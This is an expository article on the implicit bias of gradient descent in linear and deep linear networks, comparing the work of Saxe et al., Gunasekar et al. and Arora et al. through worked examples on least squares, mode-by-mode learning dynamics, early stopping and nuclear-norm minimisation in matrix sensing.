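# The implicit bias of gradient descent in linear networks, and how far it predicts nonlinear ones: Saxe et al., Gunasekar et al. and Arora et al. compared

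## What is implicit bias, and why study it in linear networks?

Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that have the same loss (error on the training data). It matters most for neural networks, which usually have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights bring the training error to zero. Some of these settings predict new data well and others badly, and the training method partly determines which kind is found.

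In the best-known demonstration of the problem, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*) trained an Inception network with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10, which fall into ten classes. The network fitted every training image and classified 86% of the test images correctly. They then gave the training images random labels and retrained the same architecture. It fitted every random label, but its test accuracy was 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The architecture can therefore represent classifiers that only memorise their training labels as well as ones that generalise.

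Explicit regularisation, meaning anything a practitioner adds to training to keep the solution simple, does not account for the gap. The network reached 86% without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images, and adding both raised this only to 89%. The rest comes from some combination of architecture, data and training algorithm, and implicit bias is the algorithm's contribution. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that the task is to describe the algorithm's preference for some solutions over others without looking at test data. Whether that preference helps networks generalise is a separate question, because an implicit bias defined as whatever makes them generalise would explain nothing.

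### The simplest case: least squares

Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 2. A perfect fit requires

w₁ + 2w₂ = 2,

which is one equation in two unknowns. The points (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8) all satisfy it, as does every other point on the same line, and the squared loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 2)² is zero at all of them.

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient of the loss. Here the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 2) · (1, 2), the current error times the training input. The error changes from step to step, but every step is a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2), which meets the line of solutions only at (0.4, 0.8). With a step size of 0.1, the error halves at each step, and the weights move through (0.2, 0.4),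 (0.3, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.7) towards (0.4, 0.8).

The general proof is hardly longer. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs and let y hold the targets, with more weights than examples. The loss ½‖Xw − y‖² has gradient Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gradient descent from zero thus never leaves the span of the data. Suppose it converges to some ŵ with Xŵ = y. Any other solution has the form ŵ + v with Xv = 0, so v is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to ŵ, which is a sum of such inputs. By Pythagoras,

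‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖²,

which is larger than ‖ŵ‖² unless v = 0. Gradient descent has found the one solution of least Euclidean norm. The step size has to be small enough for convergence (below 0.4 in the example), but otherwise plays no part. The result is old: *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) credits it to Engl and colleagues in 1996.

The loss has no term for length, so the preference comes entirely from the algorithm and its starting point. If the weights start from (1, 0) instead, they again move along (1, 2) and end at (1.2, 0.4). Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, prove the general result that the weights end at the zero-loss solution nearest to their starting point. A different algorithm can have a different bias. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, goes from the origin to (0, 1) if it fully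 adjusts the second weight first, and to (2, 0) if it fully adjusts the first weight first.

The least-norm solution may also be wrong. If the targets depend only on the second input, the correct weights are (0, 1), and gradient descent does not find them. But the least-norm property is useful for theory. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives a bound on the test error of the least-norm solution, which is useful as long as the solution's complexity does not grow quickly as the amount of data increases.

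Most of the theory replaces gradient descent by gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. The weights θ then follow a differential equation,

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

where L is the loss. In the example the solution is w(t) = (1 − e^(−5t)) · (0.4, 0.8), a straight run to the same end point. Calculus makes flows much easier to solve than sequences of steps, though for more complicated models the two can end in different places.

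For every model, theorists would like to find a function R such that training ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest R. For least squares, R is the distance from the initial weights. Chou and colleagues do not expect such a simple result for a deep nonlinear network, and researchers disagree about whether one holds even for the product of two matrices.

### Matrices, and several meanings of "simple"

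A linear model with several outputs is a matrix, and matrices have more than one natural measure of simplicity. Most of these measures depend on the singular values. Every matrix M maps some set of mutually perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … to mutually perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, stretching them by factors σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. These factors are the singular values, and each pair of directions uᵢ, vᵢ is a mode. The matrix is the sum M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ….

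The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm is their sum, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the Euclidean length of the vector of all the matrix's entries. Rank counts a singular value of 0.001 as much as one of 1,000. Effective rank accounts for their relative sizes and is defined as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the nuclear norm. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and otherwise lies between 1 and the rank.

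Consider a 2 by 2 matrix with first row (1, 2) and second row (2, z), where z is unknown:

| z | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56, 1.56 | 2 | 1.94 | 4.12 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| 3.9 | 4.92, 0.02 | 2 | 1.03 | 4.94 | 4.92 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Which z is simplest depends on the measure. The Frobenius norm is smallest at z = 0 and the nuclear norm at z = 1. The rank is 1 only at z = 4, where the second row is twice the first. At z = 3.9 the rank is still 2, but the effective rank is close to 1.

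Filling in z is a tiny case of matrix completion, the task of recovering a matrix from some of its entries. Another example is a table of film ratings in which each viewer has rated only a few films. Arora and colleagues treat the observed entries as the training set and the average error on the unseen entries as the test error. Matrix sensing is the general version, in which each training example gives a weighted sum of the unknown matrix's entries rather than a single entry.

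Neither task can be solved for an arbitrary matrix, since the missing numbers could be anything. Both become feasible when the unknown matrix has low rank. A 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5, used in one of Arora and colleagues' experiments, has 10,000 entries but only 975 degrees of freedom. Given enough entries of a low-rank matrix and some technical conditions, the matrix of least nuclear norm that fits them is exactly the true one. With few entries it may not be, as the small example shows if the true matrix has z = 4. The tasks are a good test-bed because the experimenter knows what structure is in the data and can measure whether training finds it.

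Gradient descent applied directly to the entries of the matrix does not recover the unobserved ones. An unobserved entry does not appear in the loss, so its gradient is always zero and it keeps its initial value. If all entries start at zero, gradient descent fits the observed entries and predicts 0 for the rest. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, derive this as the matrix form of the least-norm result, since the solution has the smallest Frobenius norm among matrices that fit the observed entries.

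The matrix can instead be written as a product W₂W₁ of two full-size square matrices, with gradient descent run on the factors. The model can still represent exactly the same matrices, since every matrix is such a product. But each entry of W₁ affects a whole column of the product and each entry of W₂ affects a whole row, so fitting the observed entries also changes the unobserved ones. The factorization therefore changes the implicit bias.

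The same thing happens in the example with two weights. If we write w₁ and w₂ each as a product of two factors and start all four factors at 0.01, gradient flow ends near (0.01, 0.995) instead of (0.4, 0.8). This is consistent with a theorem on sparse solutions that Chou and colleagues present.

### Two ways to make a network linear

The product W₂W₁ is a small neural network. An ordinary network alternates multiplication by weight matrices with a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Without the activations it becomes a deep linear network,

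f(x) = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x,

where the depth N is the number of weight matrices. Its output is linear in the input x, and multiplying out the matrices gives a single product matrix W that does the same job. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, describe such networks as a theoretical surrogate for practical deep learning: trivial in what they can express, but not in how they train.

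The smallest example has one input, one output and two weights, f(x) = abx. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, so the loss is ½(1 − ab)². If a single weight c replaced the product ab, the loss would be ½(1 − c)², a parabola with one minimum. As a function of a and b, however, the loss is not convex. Between any two points, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. But (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, and their midpoint, (0, 0), has loss ½.

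Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, analyze the loss landscape of this case. The minima form the curve ab = 1. The origin is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs.

Cohen and Razin give an argument that covers every depth. When all the weights are zero, changing any one layer leaves the product at zero, so the gradient vanishes. If the loss were convex in the weights, the origin would be a global minimum, which is true only if the zero map fits the data as well as any other. Depth therefore makes training a nonlinear, non-convex problem even when the network computes only linear maps.

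The other surrogate keeps the activations and simplifies the dependence on the weights. It replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀,

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. This linearised network is linear in θ but, for a network with activations, still nonlinear in x. Training it with squared loss is ordinary least squares, with ∇f(x; θ₀) taking the place of the input, so the proof above applies unchanged. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it does so at the fitting weights nearest to θ₀. The inner products of these gradients form the neural tangent kernel, through which much of the theory of linearised networks runs.

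Expanding f(x) = abx around a = 2, b = 1 shows the error in this approximation. The linearised network is (a + 2b − 2)x. To fit an output of 2.5 at x = 1, gradient descent on the linearised network moves the weights from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.2). With those weights, the original network outputs 2.52. The error of 0.02 is the product of the two weight changes, 0.1 and 0.2, so it is small only while the weights stay close to their starting values. Around (0, 0) the approximation is useless, because the gradient is zero there and the linearised network outputs 0 whatever its weights.

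Linearisation in the weights describes lazy training, in which the network's internal features barely change. Deep linear networks can also undergo rich training, in which the features change substantially, typically when the initial weights are small.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares deep linear networks with linearised networks. Deep linear networks retain the saddle points, abrupt transitions during training and strong dependence on initial weights found in real networks, but they cannot fit a nonlinear function. Linearised networks can fit nonlinear functions and reproduce several facts about test error, but they lose feature learning and non-convexity, and often overstate how much data a real network needs. Both differ from ordinary networks in more than size, and evidence from one does not automatically apply to the other.

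Three groups that did much of the founding work on deep linear networks asked different questions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, asked in what order, and how fast, a network learns the modes of its task. In the case they solved, the data determine the whole linear map, so with a wide enough hidden layer only one product matrix fits, and any bias shows in what the network learns first. Gunasekar and colleagues asked where training ends when many matrices fit the data, and conjectured that a two-factor model started near zero reaches the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues asked what changes when the product has more than two factors, and their results led them to doubt that any norm describes the bias, even at depth two.

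## In what order does a deep linear network learn?

A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns the strongest mode of its task first and the weaker ones later, and it learns each one fairly suddenly. Saxe and colleagues showed this with an explicit formula for the whole course of training. The formula assumes whitened inputs and specially chosen initial weights, but it also describes training from small random weights quite well.

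### Splitting the network into modes

Take a network with two weight matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and let the loss be half the squared error, summed over the training examples. The gradient depends on the data only through two matrices. C is the sum of yxᵀ over the examples, where y is the target, and records how each output varies with each input. K is the sum of xxᵀ and records how the inputs vary with one another. Gradient flow on the two layers is

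τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁K),

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁K)W₁ᵀ,

where τ is the inverse of the step size, so that t counts steps of gradient descent. The right-hand sides contain products of three weight matrices, which makes the equations hard to solve in general.

Whitening, a common preprocessing step, transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. K is then the identity matrix, and the loss becomes ½‖C − W₂W₁‖² plus a constant, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Training amounts to making W₂W₁ equal to C. The singular value decomposition C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … splits this task into modes, and sᵢ measures how strongly the input along vᵢ covaries with the output along uᵢ.

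The initial weights must be built from the same modes. Let r₁, r₂, … be perpendicular unit directions in the hidden layer, one per mode. Let W₁ map vᵢ to aᵢrᵢ, and let W₂ map rᵢ to bᵢuᵢ. The product W₂W₁ then maps vᵢ to aᵢbᵢuᵢ, so it already has the right directions, and only the strengths aᵢbᵢ are left to learn. Such weights are called aligned, or decoupled.

Putting them into the first equation gives a change in W₁ that is a sum of terms bᵢ(sᵢ − aᵢbᵢ)rᵢvᵢᵀ. This has the same form as W₁ itself, so the directions never turn, and the same holds for W₂. Only the numbers change. For each mode, dropping the index,

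τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

These are the equations of the one-input network f(x) = abx with target s. Training thousands of interacting weights reduces to solving separate problems with two unknowns each.

### A conserved quantity

The two equations give

τ d(a² − b²)/dt = 2ab(s − ab) − 2ab(s − ab) = 0,

so a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry: doubling a and halving b leaves the product, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In the plane of a and b, training follows a hyperbola until it reaches the curve ab = s.

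As a result, weights that start small end up almost equal in size. Suppose a starts at 0.02 and b at 0.01, so a² − b² = 0.0003. If s = 4, both weights finish close to 2. Their sum is then about 4, so they differ by less than 0.0001.

In the matrix version, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is constant. This follows from the product rule: if G = C − W₂W₁K, then W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both have the time derivative (W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂)/τ. The proof doesn't require whitened inputs or aligned weights. It works for any differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through the product matrix, and in a deeper network it applies to every pair of neighbouring layers.

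Weights are balanced if this difference is zero, so that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for every neighbouring pair of layers. Balanced weights stay balanced under gradient flow. Wendin and Altafini prove that all layers of a balanced network have the same nonzero singular values, and that the output directions of each layer match the input directions of the next. Those directions need not be the modes of the data, so weights can be balanced without being aligned with the data. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), Fukumizu had already solved the two-layer equations for balanced weights in 1998, and later work extended that solution to some unbalanced weights.

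### The learning curve of one mode

Suppose now that a = b, and let u = ab be the current strength of the mode (u without an index is a number, not an output direction). Then

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, and its solution from an initial strength u₀ is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

While u is small, s − u is close to s and u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. As u approaches s the growth slows down, which gives an S-shaped curve. The mode reaches half its final strength at

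t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

For small u₀, this time is inversely proportional to s, apart from the slowly varying logarithm, so a mode twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

Learning time depends on s because each mode's strength is the product of two weights, a and b. The gradient for a contains b as a factor, and the gradient for b contains a, so each weight grows slowly until the other has grown. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) compares this with a network that has a single weight matrix. In that network τ du/dt = s − u, so each mode starting at zero follows u = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). All modes are half-learned at 0.69τ, whatever their strength, and none has an S-shaped learning curve.

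Take a task with two modes, s = 4 and s = 1, both starting at u₀ = 0.001. The formulas give:

| Time | Two layers: s = 4 | Two layers: s = 1 | Effective rank | One layer: s = 4 | One layer: s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.03 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.05 | 1.07 | 3.46 | 0.86 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 3.93 | 0.98 |
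| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.96 | 1.63 | 3.97 | 0.99 |

The effective rank is that of the two-layer network, which has half-learned the strong mode at 1.04τ and the weak mode at 3.45τ. At 2τ the product matrix is effectively rank one, although it starts and ends with rank two. The loss falls from 8.5 to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong mode, stays near that level for a while, and then falls towards zero. On this plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, where the strong mode is fully learned and the weak mode is absent.

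A smaller initial strength separates the modes further in time, though modes of equal strength still rise together. With u₀ = 0.000001, the half-learning times are 1.90τ and 6.91τ. In the *Supplementary Information*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli show that the rise takes up a vanishing share of the training time as the initial strength goes to zero, because the wait before the rise gets longer but the rise does not.

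The order in which the network learns the modes depends on the correlations in C, and it can differ from the order of their strengths in the final map. Saxe and colleagues extend the solution to inputs that are not white, provided that the directions vᵢ are also the principal directions of the inputs. If the inputs have variance k along such a direction, the equation becomes τ du/dt = 2u(s − ku), and the mode ends at s/k. A mode with s = 1 and k = ¼ ends at strength 4, and one with s = 2 and k = 2 ends at strength 1. The network still learns the weaker mode first, because its initial growth rate is twice as high.

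The order also depends on the algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that spectral gradient descent, which equalises the singular values of each update, finishes learning the smaller modes first.

### Starting from small random weights

The formula is useful because small random weights come close to the aligned case on their own. People don't initialise practical networks with the modes of the training data, since finding those modes would already solve the linear problem.

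Consider the start of training, when the product W₂W₁ is still negligible next to C. For a given mode, let p = W₁v be the hidden layer's response to the input direction, and let q = W₂ᵀu be the hidden direction that the second layer reads out along the output direction u. The equations of gradient flow reduce to

τ dp/dt = sq,  τ dq/dt = sp.

The sum p + q therefore grows like e^(st/τ), while the difference p − q shrinks like e^(−st/τ). The two vectors become nearly equal before either is large, so for each mode the two layers align along a shared hidden direction with nearly equal strengths, as the formula assumes. The vectors grow fastest for the strongest mode.

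This does not guarantee that different modes use perpendicular hidden directions. If the directions overlap, the modes interfere. In the full equations, this interference appears as a force that pushes the overlapping directions apart, and it delays learning.

Saxe and colleagues tested the approximation on 32 mutually perpendicular input patterns, each with 1,000 features to predict. They generated the features on a binary tree with the patterns at its tips. Each feature starts as +1 or −1 at the root and flips with probability 0.1 along each branch, so patterns on neighbouring branches share most of their features. They compared the formula with a simulated linear network with 32 hidden units, started from small random weights, and with a similar network that used tanh activations. For seven modes, the curves from the formula and both networks agreed reasonably well, and the strong modes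 came first.

The agreement for the linear network is good evidence that exact alignment is not essential. The agreement for the tanh network is weaker evidence about nonlinear networks in general, because tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so early training would look similar anyway. Saxe and colleagues expected the match to depend on the problem, and later experiments with nonlinear networks have tested the match much more severely.

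*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves, under weaker assumptions than those of the original solution, that a two-layer network learns its components one after another in the limit of vanishing initial weights. It also shows the same for gradient descent with small but finite steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds the same stages in simulations with randomly sampled training examples, though each stage takes longer.

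### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe and colleagues used tree-structured data because they were interested in how children acquire concepts. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animal versus plant, before finer ones. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues argue that this order follows from the learning dynamics when the data are hierarchical.

The smallest example in Saxe et al. has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property. The two animals can move and the two plants have roots. Only the canary can fly, only the salmon can swim, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. Up to a common factor, the table of items and properties has singular values 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. The first mode contains what all the items share, and the second separates animals from plants. The last two separate canary from salmon and oak from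 rose. A two-layer linear network learns modes with larger singular values first, so it learns the shared property, then the difference between animals and plants, and finally the individual items.

During training, the deep network makes a mistake that no training example supports. The correct value of "can fly" for the salmon is 0. The first mode contributes 0.25 to the prediction because one item in four can fly, the second adds 0.25 because one animal in two can, and the third subtracts 0.5. If the network learned the modes strictly one at a time, the prediction would rise from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.5, and then return to 0. The total error over all items and properties falls throughout, even while this error grows. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to false beliefs that children form without ever observing an example, such as that worms have bones. A network with a single weight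 matrix learns all modes at once and provably never makes this kind of temporary error.

For features that change at random along a tree, as in the 32-pattern experiment, Saxe et al. prove that modes for distinctions near the root have larger singular values than those near the tips. If every split has the same number of branches, learning time grows exponentially with the level of detail. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network showed the same order of learning. The network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

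This is only suggestive as an account of human learning. It shows that the pattern can arise without nonlinear activations, but not that children learn by anything like gradient descent, and some evidence does not fit the simplest version. People name things most readily at an intermediate level, "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", whereas the tree model always favours the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues can obtain the intermediate advantage by assuming a different set of similarities, in which the intermediate categories are very unlike each other.

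### More than two layers

The derivation carries over to N weight matrices if each layer's output directions are the next layer's input directions, and the first and last layers match the modes of the data. Each mode then has N strengths a₁, …, a_N, one per layer, and the difference between the squares of any two is conserved. If all N start equal to a, the strength of the mode is u = aᴺ. Each factor changes at the rate aᴺ⁻¹(s − u)/τ, and u changes at Naᴺ⁻¹ times that rate. So

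τ du/dt = N u^(2 − 2/N) (s − u).

For N = 1 the exponent is 0 and the equation is that of the single matrix. For N = 2 it is the logistic equation. The exponent rises to 4/3 for three matrices and approaches 2 for very deep networks, so a weak mode starts more slowly compared with its later growth. (Arora and colleagues later derived how the singular values move without assuming that the weights match the modes of the data.)

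With a fixed step size and a fixed initial u, the factor N would make very deep networks learn faster. But the largest stable step size shrinks roughly as 1/N. After correcting for this, Saxe and colleagues found that the number of steps stays finite as the depth goes to infinity. The extra delay compared with a two-matrix network is roughly proportional to s/u₀.

The finite delay can still be long. By their formulas, with s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, an infinitely deep network takes about 73 times as long to train as a two-matrix one, if training ends when the mode reaches 0.999. For u₀ = 0.1 the ratio is about 2. This comparison also assumes that the whole product starts at the same strength whatever the depth. If each layer's weights instead started at a fixed size below 1, the product would shrink exponentially with depth and the delay would grow without limit.

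Saxe et al. checked the prediction on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using networks with 3 to 100 layers of neurons (2 to 99 weight matrices) and 1,000 units in each hidden layer. They started the networks from aligned weights with u₀ = 0.001, tried twenty step sizes at each depth, and counted the steps until the training error fell below a fixed threshold. The count levelled off as depth increased, and the best step size fell roughly as 1/N. MNIST images are not white, but their principal directions nearly coincide with the input directions of the task, as the extended solution requires. Because the weights started out aligned, the experiment tests the depth equation but not the claim that networks align by themselves.

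Saxe and colleagues proposed random orthogonal matrices as initial weights for practical training. The singular values of a product of orthogonal matrices all equal 1 at any depth, whereas a product of many random Gaussian matrices has a few very large singular values and many close to zero. On MNIST, learning time did not depend on depth when the initial weights were orthogonal, but it grew with depth when they were suitably scaled Gaussian ones.

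Following this advice makes the order of modes less distinct, because a large initial strength speeds up training but a clear sequence requires a small one. In the two-mode example, an aligned start at u₀ = 1 would mean the weak mode was complete before training began.

### The end point and early stopping

None of this changes where training ends. Saxe and colleagues draw on a 1989 analysis by Baldi and Hornik, which showed that the loss of a two-layer linear network has saddle points but no local minima other than the global ones. If the hidden layer has h units, the product matrix can have rank at most h, and the only stable outcome is

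s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s_h u_h v_hᵀ,

the best approximation to C of that rank. With one hidden unit, the two-mode network would end with the mode of strength 4 and nothing else. A network that had learned only the mode of strength 1 would be at a saddle point. With two or more hidden units the product ends at C itself, which is also where a single weight matrix ends.

The implicit bias therefore lies in the path that training takes. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* identifies the intermediate solutions as those of reduced-rank regression, which is least squares with a limit on the rank of the matrix. This limit rises in stages during training, so stopping early acts like choosing a limit on the rank, which it does not do when there is only a single weight matrix.

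Whether stopping early helps depends on what the later modes contain. In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) studied the case where those modes contain noise. They generated targets from a low-rank "teacher" matrix, added random noise, and trained a linear network on the result. C is then the teacher matrix plus a noise matrix, and the test error measures the network's distance from the teacher alone.

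With 100 inputs, 50 outputs and a teacher with a single mode, the singular values of the noise form a band from about 0.29 to 1.71, in the units that Lampinen and Ganguli use. Random matrix theory gives a threshold for the strength of the teacher's mode, which is 0.84 in this case. If the mode is weaker than that, it disappears into the band, and the leading modes of C retain no trace of its direction. A stronger mode stands out from the band, but the noise inflates its strength and tilts its direction. For example, a teacher mode of strength 3 appears in C with strength 3.25.

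The network learns this mode before the noise. With u₀ = 0.001, the mode is half-learned at 1.24τ and the strongest noise mode at 2.18τ. Between these times, the product matrix contains most of the signal and little noise. If the initial weights are small enough, the theory gives a test error of about 0.16 at the best stopping time, on a scale where a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. Training to the end raises the expected error to 5.6, because the network then reproduces all the noise.

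For a single weight matrix on the same data, stopping at the best time reduces the error only to 0.85. All its modes grow in proportion, so stopping early shrinks signal and noise by the same factor. Both models reach the same final map, so the difference in error comes entirely from the order of learning.

In simulations with random initial weights, Lampinen and Ganguli found nearly the same minimum test error as the theory predicts for aligned initial weights, but the networks reached it slightly later. With four weight matrices, the delay was much longer because the layers took longer to align, but the minimum still matched. The advantage depends on small initial weights. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, found that large ones harm generalisation in deep linear networks when data are limited.

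Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit random labels, but fitting them often takes longer than fitting real ones. The same theory accounts for this delay. In the linear model, randomising the targets spreads their variance over many modes, each weaker than the original signal, so the first drop in training error comes later.

Saxe and colleagues use a similar threshold to determine when a network can detect a category hidden among irrelevant items and features. They define the category's coherence as its signal-to-noise ratio times its number of items times its number of features, divided by the square root of the product of the total numbers of items and features. A network recovers at least part of the category if the coherence exceeds 1, and none of it otherwise. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence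 of 1.26.

Learning the strong modes first is a useful bias for data of this kind, but not the best one. When the teacher has several modes, noise inflates the strongest mode's value in C, so that mode has usually overshot its ideal strength by the time the weaker ones appear, and no single stopping time is right for all of them. Lampinen and Ganguli's method computes the singular values of C, discards those inside the noise band and shrinks each of the others by its own optimal amount. They prove that its test error is never higher than that of gradient descent with the best stopping time.

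## Which of many fitting matrices does gradient descent choose?

In the previous section, the data determined the whole linear map, so the implicit bias could affect only the path of training. With fewer measurements than unknowns, many matrices fit the data, and the bias also affects which one training reaches. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training from tiny weights leads to the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, and they proved this for measurements that commute. The conjecture is false in full generality, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but it holds in some important cases.

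### A factorisation that leaves the rank free

The unknown X is an n by n positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Its singular values are therefore its eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each of the m measurements yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ is a weighted sum of the entries of X, where Aᵢ is a known symmetric matrix of weights.

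Gunasekar and colleagues write X = UUᵀ and run gradient descent on U. Because U is also n by n, UUᵀ can equal any n by n positive semidefinite matrix, and neither the model nor the loss favours low rank. The restriction to positive semidefinite matrices loses little generality, since any rectangular matrix can be a block of a larger positive semidefinite matrix.

Let rᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ − yᵢ be the error on measurement i, and let R = r₁A₁ + … + r_mA_m. Up to a constant that rescales time, gradient flow on U is dU/dt = −RU, and the product rule gives

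dX/dt = −(RX + XR).

Gradient flow on X itself would be dX/dt = −R. With the factorisation, the rate of change also depends on X, so the parts of X that are close to zero grow slowly at first, like the modes of a two-layer network.

### Two weights

If X and all the Aᵢ are diagonal, the problem becomes least squares with each weight written as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ². For the earlier example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, the flow is

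dw₁/dt = −2rw₁,  dw₂/dt = −4rw₂,  with r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 2.

If both weights start at α, then w₁ = αe^S and w₂ = αe^(2S), where S is −2 times the integral of r over time. So w₂ = w₁²/α throughout training, and training ends where this parabola meets the line of solutions. For α = 10⁻⁴, the intersection satisfies 20,000w₁² + w₁ = 2, which gives the earlier end point of about (0.010, 0.995). During training, w₂ grows by a factor of nearly 10,000, while w₁ grows by a factor of only about 100.

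Starting at 10⁻⁶ instead leaves w₁ at about 0.001, and as α goes to zero the end point approaches (0, 1). This solution is sparse, meaning that some of its weights are zero, and it has the smallest ℓ₁ norm (sum of absolute values) of all solutions. Its norm is 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8), which gradient descent on w reaches, and 2 for (2, 0). For a diagonal matrix, the nuclear norm equals the ℓ₁ norm of the diagonal.

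Gunasekar and colleagues derive the same result for any number of nonnegative weights, assuming that the end points converge as α shrinks and that their limit fits the data. The survey by Chou and colleagues gives a version that proves convergence to a fitting solution for each α. It also shows that, with d weights that each start at α, the ℓ₁ norm exceeds its minimum Q by at most a fraction ln d / ln(Q/(dα)). In the example, the bound is 8% and the true excess is 0.5%. Writing w = u² − v² allows negative weights as well, and essentially the same result holds.

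The bound shrinks very slowly as α goes to zero. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found that when the solution of least ℓ₁ norm is unique, the actual distance to it shrinks in proportion to α^(1−ϱ), where ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. In the example ϱ = ½, so the error is about √α, which gives the 0.010 above. In their simulations with noisy targets, ϱ was very close to 1, and reducing the initial weights lowered the error only slowly.

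*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the path to this solution when the initial weights are vanishingly small. Each weight grows at a rate set by how strongly its input correlates with the remaining error. The first weight to reach a noticeable size quickly settles at the value that fits the data best, which changes the remaining error and therefore the growth rates of the other weights. This process repeats until the network fits the data. All active weights readjust in each round, and some may return to zero. In the example, one round is enough because w₂ can fit the data alone.

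### The conjecture

Suppose gradient flow starts at αX₀, where X₀ is any full-rank matrix, and runs to convergence. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, for general measurements, if the end points converge to a matrix X̂ as α approaches zero, and X̂ fits all the measurements, then X̂ has the minimum nuclear norm among the positive semidefinite matrices that fit them.

The initial matrix needs full rank because the flow never changes the rank of X in finite time. A matrix that starts with rank one keeps rank one. When training from a full-rank start approaches a low-rank matrix, some eigenvalues shrink toward zero without reaching it.

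The assumption of a perfect fit is mild, because when U is full-size, every local minimum of the loss is global, and gradient flow converges to one from almost every starting point. The conjecture assumes nothing about the Aᵢ and doesn't require the data to come from a low-rank matrix. It predicts which fitting matrix training reaches, but not whether that matrix is a good reconstruction.

A matrix with a small nuclear norm often has low rank, but not always. If the only measurement is the trace, every fitting matrix has the same nuclear norm, so the conjecture is trivially true. The flow reduces to dX/dt = −2rX, which only rescales the initial matrix, so training from a full-rank start ends at full rank even though rank-one solutions exist.

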